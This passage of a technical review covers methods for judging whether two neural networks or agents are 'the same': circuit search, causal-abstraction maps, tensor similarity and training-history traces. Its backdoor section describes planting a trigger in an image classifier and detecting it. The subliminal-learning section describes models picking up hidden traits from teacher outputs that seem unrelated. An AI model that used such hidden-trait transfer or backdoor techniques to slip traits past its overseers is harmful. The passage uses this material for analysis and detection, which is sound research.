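Language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits that perform well on a task but share very little structure. One circuit contained only three connections, and none was individually indispensable. Low overlap between two agents' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the agents compute differently. A researcher first needs to know how much the circuits overlap when the same search is run repeatedly on one agent.

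### Circuit size

A less demanding comparison looks only at the size of each network's smallest circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then tested every set of hidden neurons with interchange interventions and recorded how often the output changed as expected. The smallest set that succeeded in over 90% of trials had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

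They also tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben had lunch, and Ann gave the bill to" with the right name. Each model has 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the answer, while GPT-2 small needed three.

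These sizes depend on the threshold. When He and colleagues raised it to 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others three. One model's circuit size went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. If the best pair of neurons succeeds in 91% of trials in one agent and 89% in another, a 90% threshold gives them different circuit sizes even though the agents are nearly the same.

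Establishing a claim also takes much more testing when the true result is close to the threshold. He and colleagues prove that establishing a claim with error probability α takes at least ln(1/α)/*D** trials on average, where *D** is the information each trial gives, under the best experimental design, for distinguishing the network from the nearest one for which the claim is false. If the claim is that a set of neurons succeeds in over 90% of trials, *D** is the KL divergence between the set's true success rate and 90%. For α = 5%, the minimum average is about 180 trials at a true rate of 95% and about 5,200 at 91%.

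A difference in circuit size shows that two agents differ at the level of neurons or heads, but equal size is much weaker evidence of a match, since two circuits of three neurons can work in different ways.

### Maps that are too flexible

The search for an algorithm inside a network has a further problem. Distributed alignment search rotates the network's activity before swapping parts of it, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm that solves a task can then be mapped onto any network that solves it, under these conditions:

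- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can;
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
- in every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output;
- the network's neurons can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The theorem covers interventions that use values from real inputs, as interchange interventions do. The coin agents show why such a map can exist. Suppose a researcher claims that Agent B, which stores the whole sequence of tosses, keeps a running count of heads, as Agent A does. A flexible map can read the sequence HTH from B's state, count the heads and put the result, 2, in a separate coordinate. The researcher replaces the 2 with 0, the count for TTT, and reverses the map. The reversed map only has to produce some state from which B predicts 1/5, as the claimed algorithm would. B passes the test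 even though the map did the counting, so the test can't distinguish B from A.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on the matching task, where a network checks two pairs and reports whether both checks give the same result. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as if the separate checks were harder to find there. With a flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

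The same result held for Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of choosing the right name. Flexible maps gave 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that first checks the order of the names, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. But the existence of a map doesn't guarantee that training will find it. On the matching task, one algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and further tests suggested that the flexible map was too small for it.

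Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks encode variables linearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly, but they cited small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly non-linear. If an algorithm fits one agent but not another under a linear map, the second agent may use a different algorithm or the same algorithm with a different encoding.

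*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead researchers by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable they are looking for. The risk was higher with more flexible maps. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Testing the map on new inputs is necessary but not enough, because Sutter and colleagues already measured accuracy on held-out data. A comparison with untrained networks is more informative. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map worked almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Simpler maps reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. To compare two agents, a researcher could therefore plot accuracy against the flexibility of the map, with an untrained copy of each agent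 as a baseline. This would show how much the result depends on training, but not how flexible the map should be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same dispute about probes and never settled it.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva's method does not require a proposed algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent when the same networks implement both. To allow for approximate matches, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. They calculate how far each network in either set is from the nearest network in the other, and the largest of these distances is the distance between the interpretations, *d*_interp.

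They can't list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples:

1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect the behaviour, and change them to create variants. Draw two variants of each network.
2. Check whether the first variant of network 1 has activity at least as close to its sibling's as to that of a variant of network 2. Score 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then do the same for network 2.
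3. Add the two scores, repeat the process many times and call the average total *s*. Congruity is 1 − |*s* − 1|.

Closeness here means how well a linear map turns one network's activity into the other's, in both directions. If the two networks share an interpretation, siblings should be closer only about half the time, so *s* and Congruity are both about 1. If siblings are always closer, *s* is 2 and Congruity is 0. If they are closer 70% of the time, Congruity is 0.6.

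Among the 600 transformers that detect permutations, Congruity was high between networks with the same hand-coded method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score also reflected how different the methods were.

For trained language models, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier circuit analyses of the name task, which had found one circuit in Pythia models and a different one in GPT-2 models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters counted as equivalent on this task, which supports studying a small network to explain a large one. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why.

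Measuring congruity doesn't require naming an algorithm, but it does require knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant, so the non-uniqueness of circuits can affect it too. In the four-neuron XOR network, a researcher who found the first minimal circuit would create variants by changing the last two neurons, while one who found the second would change the first two, so they could get different scores.

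### What the bounds allow

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds that connect the distance between interpretations to the difference between representations, *d*_repr:

*d*_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + *d*_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

*d*_interp ≥ (*d*_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(*K* + 1)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ₁, κ₂ | The largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation |
| δ₁, δ₂ | How far each network's layers and outputs are from being linearly predictable from each other |
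| Δ | A limit on how much the two networks' outputs differ on the task |
| ω | How much of the distance between implementations the representations can miss |
| *K* | How strongly a small change in the first circuit can affect its representation |

Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ are 0.5, δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.05, Δ is 0.02, ω is 0.01 and *K* is 1. If the representations differ by 0.6, the interpretations must be at least 0.24 apart, so a large difference in representation can rule out a shared interpretation. If the representations differ by only 0.1, the interpretations could be identical or up to 1.24 apart, so a close match can't establish that the interpretation is shared. It could do so only if every interpretation had a narrow range of implementations.

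Flexible maps widen that range. Sutter and colleagues showed that almost any circuit counts as an implementation if the map between circuit and interpretation is unrestricted. Sun and Toneva point out that κ is then as large as possible, so the upper bound is uninformative.

Idle neurons weaken the lower bound. Adding a large idle neuron to the XOR difference network makes δ large, because no linear function of the network's outputs can predict that neuron's activity. Under the bound, the change in geometry is then no longer evidence of a different interpretation.

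The bounds also assume that a small change in a circuit has a proportionately small effect on its representation, and that the networks' outputs stay within Δ of each other. The distance between implementations must depend only on a fixed set of observable components, whose values the representations reveal to within ω. The upper bound also requires that the first network's architecture can run the second network's interpretation, with a representation of similar quality.

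Because of the assumption about observable components, the distance does not capture some differences in mechanism. For example, the distance is zero between Agent C and the twin that reads the other copy of the counts, although the two respond differently to interventions.

### Comparing weights through tensors

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare weights directly, without running the networks on any data. Their score, tensor similarity, applies to multilinear models, which multiply signals together instead of using functions such as ReLU. A basic layer computes

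*D*[(*Lx*) ⊙ (*Rx*)]

where *L*, *R* and *D* are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and *x* includes an extra entry fixed at 1. Each output is a polynomial in the inputs, and its coefficients form an array called a tensor.

Different weights can give the same polynomial. One network might compute *x*₁*x*₂ with a single neuron, while another uses two neurons to compute ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)². Because *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂*x*₁ are equal, the method averages the coefficients over the order of the inputs, which gives the two networks the same tensor. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two tensors and runs from −1 to 1. In theory, it equals 1 exactly when the two functions are the same apart from a positive scale factor.

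The preferred version weights the coefficients so that the score equals the similarity of the networks' outputs averaged over all inputs from a standard normal distribution. Calculating the score requires only the networks' weights, not sampled inputs.

A deep network's full tensor is too large to write down. With 128 inputs and three layers, it would have about 8 × 10¹⁶ coefficients per output. A recursion avoids this by tracking how much each unit in one network overlaps with each unit in the other. It starts with *G* equal to the identity matrix and updates it at each layer:

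*G*_new = *D*_A[(*L*_A*GL*_Bᵀ) ⊙ (*R*_A*GR*_Bᵀ) + (*L*_A*GR*_Bᵀ) ⊙ (*R*_A*GL*_Bᵀ)]*D*_Bᵀ

The second product inside the brackets accounts for swapping *L* and *R*. After the last layer, the overlap between the two networks is the sum of the diagonal of *G*. Their similarity is this overlap divided by the square root of the product of each network's overlap with itself. For the two networks that compute *x*₁*x*₂, all three overlaps are 1, so the similarity is 1.

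This recursion averages over input order within each layer separately, because averaging over the whole tensor would take too much computation. As a result, it can miss a match between deep networks. Suppose one network squares *x*₁ and *x*₂ and then multiplies the results, while another multiplies *x*₁ by *x*₂ and then squares the product. Both compute *x*₁²*x*₂², but their overlap after the first layer is zero, so the recursion gives a similarity of 0.

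Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present the score as a measure of mechanistic similarity. For one layer, however, a score of 1 means that two networks compute the same function up to scale, which is closer to behavioural equivalence over all inputs. It doesn't distinguish the network that multiplies directly from the one that subtracts two squares. Agents with a score of 1 can even behave differently if their outputs set the probabilities of their actions. Doubling the outputs 1 and 0 leaves the score at 1, but with the usual softmax rule it raises the probability of the first action from 0.73 to 0.88.

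### Grokking and backdoors

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer model to add numbers modulo 113. The model grokked, meaning that it fit its training data early but only later began to answer new questions correctly. They compared checkpoints by tensor similarity and found three phases: the starting weights, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new questions became perfect, and the frequencies it used to represent numbers settled only near the end. Two checkpoints with perfect accuracy could therefore still differ, partly in their outputs, since the loss was still falling.

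In another experiment, they trained a model to read house numbers and then inserted a backdoor. They put a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The model learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, while its test accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%.

The table shows how clearly each score separated checkpoints before the change from those after it. Each value is the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between periods.

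| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires knowing that the diamond is the trigger. Tensor similarity worked without that knowledge and linked the change to the right output. But it used checkpoints from before the attack, which a researcher with only the finished network wouldn't have.

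In a related experiment, the score for "9" stayed high when training continued on all ten digits, so further training alone didn't lower it. The score fell when the researchers removed the nines from the data and recovered when they put them back.

The calculation's main limitation is that it doesn't apply to most current networks, because they use functions that aren't polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that multilinear models can perform comparably. Their largest experiment used a two-layer language model.

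### Agents that differ only outside the tests

Suppose two maze agents turn left when a score is positive and right when it is negative. One agent's score is *x*₁, which is 1 if the goal is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The other agent's score is *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂*x*₃, where *x*₂ describes the wall colour and *x*₃ is the brightness of a lamp. The lamp was off in every test, so *x*₃ was 0 and the agents agreed. But if the goal is on the left, *x*₂ is −1 and the lamp's brightness is 3, the second agent's score is −0.5 and it turns right, away from the goal.

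| Method | Result for these two agents |
|---|---|
| Circuit search on the tested inputs | The same circuit, because the neuron for *x*₂*x*₃ is always 0 and removing it changes nothing |
| Interchange interventions with values from the tested inputs | The same algorithm fits both, because every value swapped into that neuron is also 0 |
| Congruity on the tested inputs | No sign of a difference, because the only extra activity is a constant 0 |
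| Tensor similarity | 0.89, so the functions differ |

The first three results are correct for the tested inputs, and Sun and Toneva define equivalence only for a stated task. With the lamp off, He and colleagues' *D** is zero, so no valid test could reliably establish that the second agent responds to the lamp, however many trials it used. The researcher would have to switch on the lamp, set the idle neuron to a value that no tested input produces, or examine the weights.

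Tensor similarity detects the difference but doesn't measure how much it matters. If the lamp's weight were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the similarity would be 0.999, although a lamp ten times as bright would still reverse the choice. The score also counts differences on inputs that may never occur.

In other cases, even testing every input isn't enough. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a feedforward chain whose outputs have the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay, so no number of tests at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

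## Comparing training histories and the traces they leave

Interventions, weights and activity provide evidence about agents as they are now. Developmental equivalence concerns how they became that way, so testing for it requires training logs, checkpoints or traces of training in the finished weights.

### Four grades of shared history

Two agents can share a training history to different degrees.

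| Grade | What the agents share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical run | Starting weights, data, data order and arithmetic | Nothing |
| Same recipe, new seed | Architecture, data set and procedure | Starting weights, data order and every checkpoint |
| Same sequence of stages | The order in which abilities appeared | The weights, the timing and possibly the recipe |
| Common starting weights | The weights at one moment, whether random or already trained | Everything that happened afterwards |

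Agents trained in identical runs also go through the same stages and start from the same weights. Agents that share a recipe, a sequence of stages or starting weights don't necessarily share either of the other two. For example, two copies of a pretrained language model start from the same weights even if someone then trains one on contracts and the other on chess games.

### Distances between checkpoints

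The simplest way to compare two paths is to measure the distance between the weights at each step *t*:

*d*ₜ = ‖*w*ₜ − *w*′ₜ‖

The distance *d*ₜ is always zero for identical runs, but it also depends on speed. If one run passes through the same weights as another at half the speed, *d*ₜ is above zero even though the route is the same. Comparing each checkpoint with the nearest one in the other run, whatever its step, avoids this problem.

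When two agents start from different weights, much of the distance between their weights may come from the arbitrary numbering of neurons. Researchers can instead compare how the checkpoints behave, as Mikulik and colleagues did when they plotted agents converging on optimal behaviour.

### Splitting one run in two

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, held the data order and every other random influence on training fixed, so that the outcome depended only on the starting weights. They then tested how much a tiny change to the weights matters:

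1. Train a network up to some step and make two copies.
2. Add a small random change to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same data in the same order.
4. Measure how far apart they finish.

One of their measures is the loss barrier. It mixes the two finished sets of weights in every proportion α and finds where the loss (the training error) rises most above the level expected from the two endpoints:

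barrier = max over α of [*L*(α*w* + (1 − α)*w*′) − α*L*(*w*) − (1 − α)*L*(*w*′)]

If the barrier is close to zero, loss stays low along the straight line between the networks. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and usually take it to mean that both networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them. For example, the network [*x*]₊ − [−*x*]₊ outputs *x*. Swapping its two neurons gives a network with the same output but with the sign of every weight flipped. Halfway between the two networks, all the weights are zero, so the output is always 0. For the inputs 1 and −1, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before mixing the weights removes this barrier.

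Kwok and colleagues ran their main experiments on a small image classifier. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they didn't eliminate the early sensitivity.

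Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers. Networks with higher barriers had less similar activity, as measured by a version of CKA. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better way of matching neurons would lower the barriers.

Starting from the same random weights therefore does little to make two networks alike, even when the training recipe and data order also match. Networks that split after some training usually have more in common. Pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones, although longer pretraining didn't always help. When BERT models were fine-tuned on two of the language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers.

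Weight distance can't replace the barrier, because the two rose together in the small image classifiers but had little or no relation in the fine-tuned language models. None of these networks was an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent's choices determine what data it sees next, which gives a small early difference another way to grow.

### Detecting stages in a gridworld agent

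Two runs may pass through the same stages even if their weights never match. Comparing runs by their stages requires a way to tell when one stage ends and the next begins. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's regret together with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the agent's current solution is.

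The coefficient λ describes how much of the weight space around a solution performs almost as well as the solution itself. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose regret is at most ε above that of the solution. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Suppose an agent has two weights and its regret near the best solution is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The weights with regret below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the regret is just *w*₁², they fill a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the circle's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A solution with a lower coefficient therefore allows more changes to its weights with little added regret, and is considered simpler in the theory.

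Elliott and colleagues prove that an idealised Bayesian learner trades regret against complexity. After *n* episodes, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

*n* × regret + λ ln *n*

Early on, the learner can favor a simple solution despite its higher regret. It switches to a more complex solution with lower regret when *n*/ln *n* reaches the difference in the coefficient λ divided by the difference in regret. If the coefficients are 28 and 126 and the regrets differ by 0.1, the switch happens after about 8,900 episodes. Elliott and colleagues haven't proved that ordinary training follows the same rule, so they tested its prediction that the coefficient should rise whenever regret suddenly drops.

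The agent moved through an 11 × 11 grid to reach a piece of cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The table gives coefficients averaged over 25 runs with different seeds.

| Phase | What the agent does | Coefficient (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
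| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The coefficient rose rapidly at each transition, as predicted. However, Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the most runs with both transitions. When the cheese could be anywhere in 70% of episodes, some but not all runs went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. Agents trained with the same recipe can therefore go through different sequences of stages, even if they all learn to reach the cheese.

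In every run, the coefficient also fell gradually during phase 3, while the policy hardly changed. The weights were still moving towards a simpler version of the same behaviour, so a researcher who watched only the agent's choices would conclude too early that development had finished. Equal coefficients don't show that two agents are at the same stage, because different policies can be equally complex. Comparing two runs therefore also requires comparing the agents' action probabilities, which Elliott and colleagues used to identify the phases.

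### A signal before the correct answer

An ability may also begin to form before it appears in behaviour. In the August 2026 preprint *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir looked for early signs of this in a 30-million-parameter transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The study used an artificial world of entities and relations. A three-hop question gives a starting entity and asks which entity a chain of three relations leads to.

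Lam-Muir trained one version of the model on symbols and another on English-like sentences. The symbolic version needed 70 epochs to exceed 95% accuracy on new three-hop questions, while the verbal version needed 13,055. During that long three-hop stage, the verbal version never answered more than 3 of 40 four-hop questions correctly, but it then mastered them in eight more epochs. The long stage may have built something reusable, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to establish that.

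Lam-Muir then trained linear probes on the model's activity just before the answer was due, using questions that the model couldn't yet answer. There were 40 possible answers.

| Share of answers predicted correctly | Verbal version | Symbolic version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseline from how often each answer occurs | 4.8% | 4.6% |
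| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

So information about the answer was present before the model could answer correctly. In the verbal version, the signal was weak, only 0.8 percentage points above the frequency baseline, and the probe never succeeded for 24 of the 40 answers. The model may not use the information the probe found, and Lam-Muir did not intervene on it. The evidence comes from one author and one artificial world.

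The study also couldn't establish whether the signal grew during training. A question counted only while the model still got it wrong, so the set of questions changed as the model improved. For example, a probe that succeeds on 10% of 50 easy questions and 2% of 50 hard ones averages 6%. Once the model learns the easy questions, they drop out and the average falls to 2%, although the model's activity for the hard questions hasn't changed. Tracking a fixed set of questions would solve this, but no usable set covering all 40 answers remained across even two successive checkpoints, so Lam-Muir did not plot a curve.

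Automatic labels for stages can also be wrong. A classifier that Lam-Muir had chosen in advance labelled the four-hop results during the long stage a "distributed climb", although accuracy was exactly zero at 71% of the 1,643 measurements, including the last. The classifier relied on the highest accuracy, so a few lucky answers were enough to produce the label.

### Reversing the order of two tasks

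A direct way to test whether training history leaves a trace is to give two networks the same start and the same final training, and vary only what happens in between. Mutlu (2026) did this in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, a single-author preprint from September. The networks were small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and are not agents in the full sense.

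Each pair of networks began with identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten epochs, while the other trained on the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Networks tend to forget earlier tasks, so without this shared phase the two might differ only because they had just trained on different digits.

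Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint in the common phase where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion within 10,000 training steps. The representation-history score measured how much their activity still differed:

*H* = 1 − (CKA in the second convolutional layer + CKA in the hidden layer before the output)/2

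A score of 0 means the geometry matches perfectly in both layers. At the matched checkpoints, the average score was 0.139, with a 95% interval from 0.127 to 0.153. Mutlu then ran five pairs for 50,000 steps of common training. Their score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 after 50,000. The difference did not shrink, but five pairs are too few to show that it keeps growing.

The difference didn't depend on splitting the digits into two groups. In another five pairs, both tasks contained all ten digits, upright in one task and rotated by 90° in the other. All five pairs met the behavioural criterion, with an average score of 0.162.

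Replacing ReLU with a function that lets through a small fraction of each negative value lowered the score after 50,000 steps from 0.155 to 0.115. Neurons can't learn from inputs for which ReLU switches them off, which may help to preserve the effects of early training. The score fell in all five pairs, but a conventional test gave *p* = 0.097, so this explanation is tentative.

To test whether the networks had the same information about the digits, Mutlu trained new linear probes on the hidden layer of all 20 pairs after 10,000 common steps. With 500 labelled images per digit, the probes' average accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points between the two histories, and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points supported treating them as equal. With 50 images per digit, the probes did 0.58 points better on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. The digits were therefore about equally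 readable under both histories when the probes had many labelled images, but perhaps not when they had few.

The networks in each pair match in accuracy but not in their answers to individual images. At the matched checkpoints, they gave different answers to 3.1% of images on average. After 10,000 steps, the average error rates for the two histories were 1.40% and 1.52%. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so at these rates they could disagree on at most 2.9% of images. Mutlu reports that they disagreed on 2.7%. If that figure comes from the same images as the error rates, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes. The pairs therefore don't show that history can change the representation while leaving behaviour the same.

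### The missing baseline

Mutlu does not report the score for two networks that learned the tasks in the same order, so we can't tell whether 0.139 is large. A useful baseline would be a pair with the same starting weights and task order, but with the images shuffled differently within each of the first two tasks, since an exact repeat of a run would score 0. Reversing the tasks would account for most of the 0.139 if such pairs scored 0.02, but almost none of it if they scored 0.13.

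Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start was enough to separate their networks, which suggests that the baseline could be well above zero. But they used different networks and images, so their results don't give its value here.

Mutlu's design still supports the weaker conclusion that the remaining difference within each pair came from the earlier training, since the starting weights and the final phase were the same. The score doesn't establish whether the order of the tasks mattered, or whether any early difference would have left a similar gap.

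The probes give some evidence that the order itself mattered. When Mutlu repeated the 50-image test with five different starting points for the probes, the networks that learned 0 to 4 first did better in 15 of 20 pairs (*p* = 0.011), whereas accidental divergence should favour each order equally often. This was the clearest result among the four amounts of data tested. Comparing networks from different pairs would be a stronger check. If order leaves a distinctive trace, two networks that learned 0 to 4 first should resemble each other more than they resemble networks that learned 5 to 9 first.

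### Inferring common starting weights

A researcher who has only the finished weights of two networks may want to know whether they have a common origin. High CKA can't settle this, because networks with separate origins may learn similar features from similar data. Comparing neurons with the same number is more informative. They may still be alike if both networks descend from the same weights, but if the networks began with separate random weights, there is no reason for neuron 5 in one to resemble the other's neuron 5 more than its neuron 9.

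A permutation test turns this into a probability. The researcher first measures the average correlation between the incoming weights of neurons with the same number. The next step is to shuffle the numbering of one network many times and repeat the measurement. If *k* of *m* shuffles score at least as high as the original numbering, then

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *m*)

For example, if the original numbering scores better than all 999 shuffles, *p* is 0.001. The test is valid if the random starting weights follow the same distribution for every neuron in the layer and the training rule treats them all alike. Using the same training data doesn't cause false alarms, because the data don't determine which neuron number learns which feature.

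A low *p* doesn't establish whether the first network descends from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. Long training can erase the resemblance between related networks, so a high *p* doesn't prove separate origins. Someone who wants to hide a network's origin can also renumber its neurons without changing its output. A researcher could try to match the neurons again before comparing them, but the simple *p*-value would no longer be valid, because matching selects for similarity and will find some even between unrelated networks.

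### Traits that pass between related networks

A common origin can also affect what one network learns from another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student network acquires a trait from a teacher by imitating outputs that seem unrelated to it. Their simplest example used digit classifiers. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

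The teacher and student started from the same random weights. Each had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

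A network with one adjustable weight shows how this can happen. Suppose its task output is 2*wx* and its extra output is 3*wx*, with *w* starting at 1. Training on the task moves the teacher's *w* to 1.5, so for *x* = 1 its extra output rises from 3 to 4.5. A student with the same starting weights can match 4.5 only by moving *w* to 1.5, which also gives it the teacher's task output of 3. A student whose extra output is −3*wx* has to move *w* to −1.5 to match 4.5, which makes its task output −3.

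Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a general version of this argument. In terms of the weights, suppose the teacher takes one small training step δ from the shared starting weights, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student reduces the squared difference between its extra outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between the two steps is

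δ · *J*ᵀ*J*δ = ‖*J*δ‖²

This overlap is never negative, so for small steps the student either improves on the teacher's task or stays the same. If the student starts from different weights, its own *J* replaces one of the two copies in the formula, and the overlap can be negative.

This guarantee covers only one step, but Kitkana and Arora found a similar effect throughout training. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, though the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When they removed the part of each update that pointed that way, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it still copied the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the small overlap caused the student to learn digit classification.

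Li and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights directly, using a smaller digit classifier.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, training only the extra outputs' own weights | 8.4% |
| Same starting weights, training only the earlier layers | 73.1% |

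The trait passed through the layers that the digit outputs and extra outputs share, and only when the student had the teacher's starting weights.

The evidence from language models is more disputed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model instructed to prefer cats wrote sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the model without the instruction named cats as its favourite animal in 91% of answers, up from 3%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the link between a preference and particular numbers is nearly arbitrary, so a model trained on the numbers can pick up the preference only if it started with the same internal structures as the model that wrote them.

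Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common shortcut for fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for matrices of intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model answered "wolf" 50% of the time when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9%.

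This criticism doesn't apply to the digit classifiers, which don't use LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer between digit classifiers works when ordinary gradient descent trains all the weights. Successful transfer between them is therefore evidence that they had the same starting weights. In language models, failed transfer is weak evidence of separate origins, because the wrong prompt or fine-tuning method can also prevent it.

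### Further training as a test

Agents with identical weights make the same choices whatever their histories, but their histories can still affect what they learn next, because many training methods keep a running memory of past updates. Suppose two agents each have a weight of 1 and a gradient of 0.2, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. If the stored update is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other, the next step changes their weights to 0.98 and 0.935. Mutlu cleared this memory before the common phase, so the trace must have been in the networks' weights.

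Earlier training history cannot affect later training once the weights, the optimiser's memory, the future data and the random choices are fixed. Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, reports a result consistent with this from thirteen training runs of a small language model. The same update had different effects on models in different states. Information about past training did not consistently improve predictions of an update's effect when the predictor already had information about the update and the model's current state. This is weak support, because the single-author preprint builds a general theory of neural systems on a small set of experiments.

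Sharing a mechanism is a looser condition than sharing weights, so it leaves more room for history to matter. Consider two networks with one ReLU neuron each:

1 × [1 × *x*]₊  and  0.1 × [10 × *x*]₊

The two networks give the same output for every input and compute it by the same steps. Suppose both are trained to output 2 when *x* is 1, and each takes one gradient step on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.005. The first network's output rises from 1 to 1.01 and the second's rises from 1 to 1.50, a difference that no test of their outputs before the step could have revealed.

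Further training can therefore serve as a test. The researcher copies both agents, resets the optimiser's state, and trains the copies on the same new data in the same order. The researcher then compares how quickly the copies learn and how they behave afterwards. The test also needs a baseline, such as several copies of one agent trained on the new data in different orders, to show how much the results vary by chance. Subliminal learning shows how sensitive such a test can be. Two untrained digit classifiers both perform at chance, but after training on the same teacher's extra outputs, one can classify most digits while the other still performs at chance.

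Matching results don't prove that two agents have the same history. The coin agents A and D saw their original data in different orders, but they would learn in exactly the same way from then on. A difference in results doesn't identify its cause, since different seeds and different tasks can both change how an agent learns.

Researchers can also use training records to decide what to test, even when the training history has no separate effect on behaviour. The two maze agents, for example, differ only when a lamp is on. If a log showed that one of them had trained with the lamp on, the researcher would have a reason to switch it on when testing them.

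## Designing one experiment that tests all four kinds of sameness

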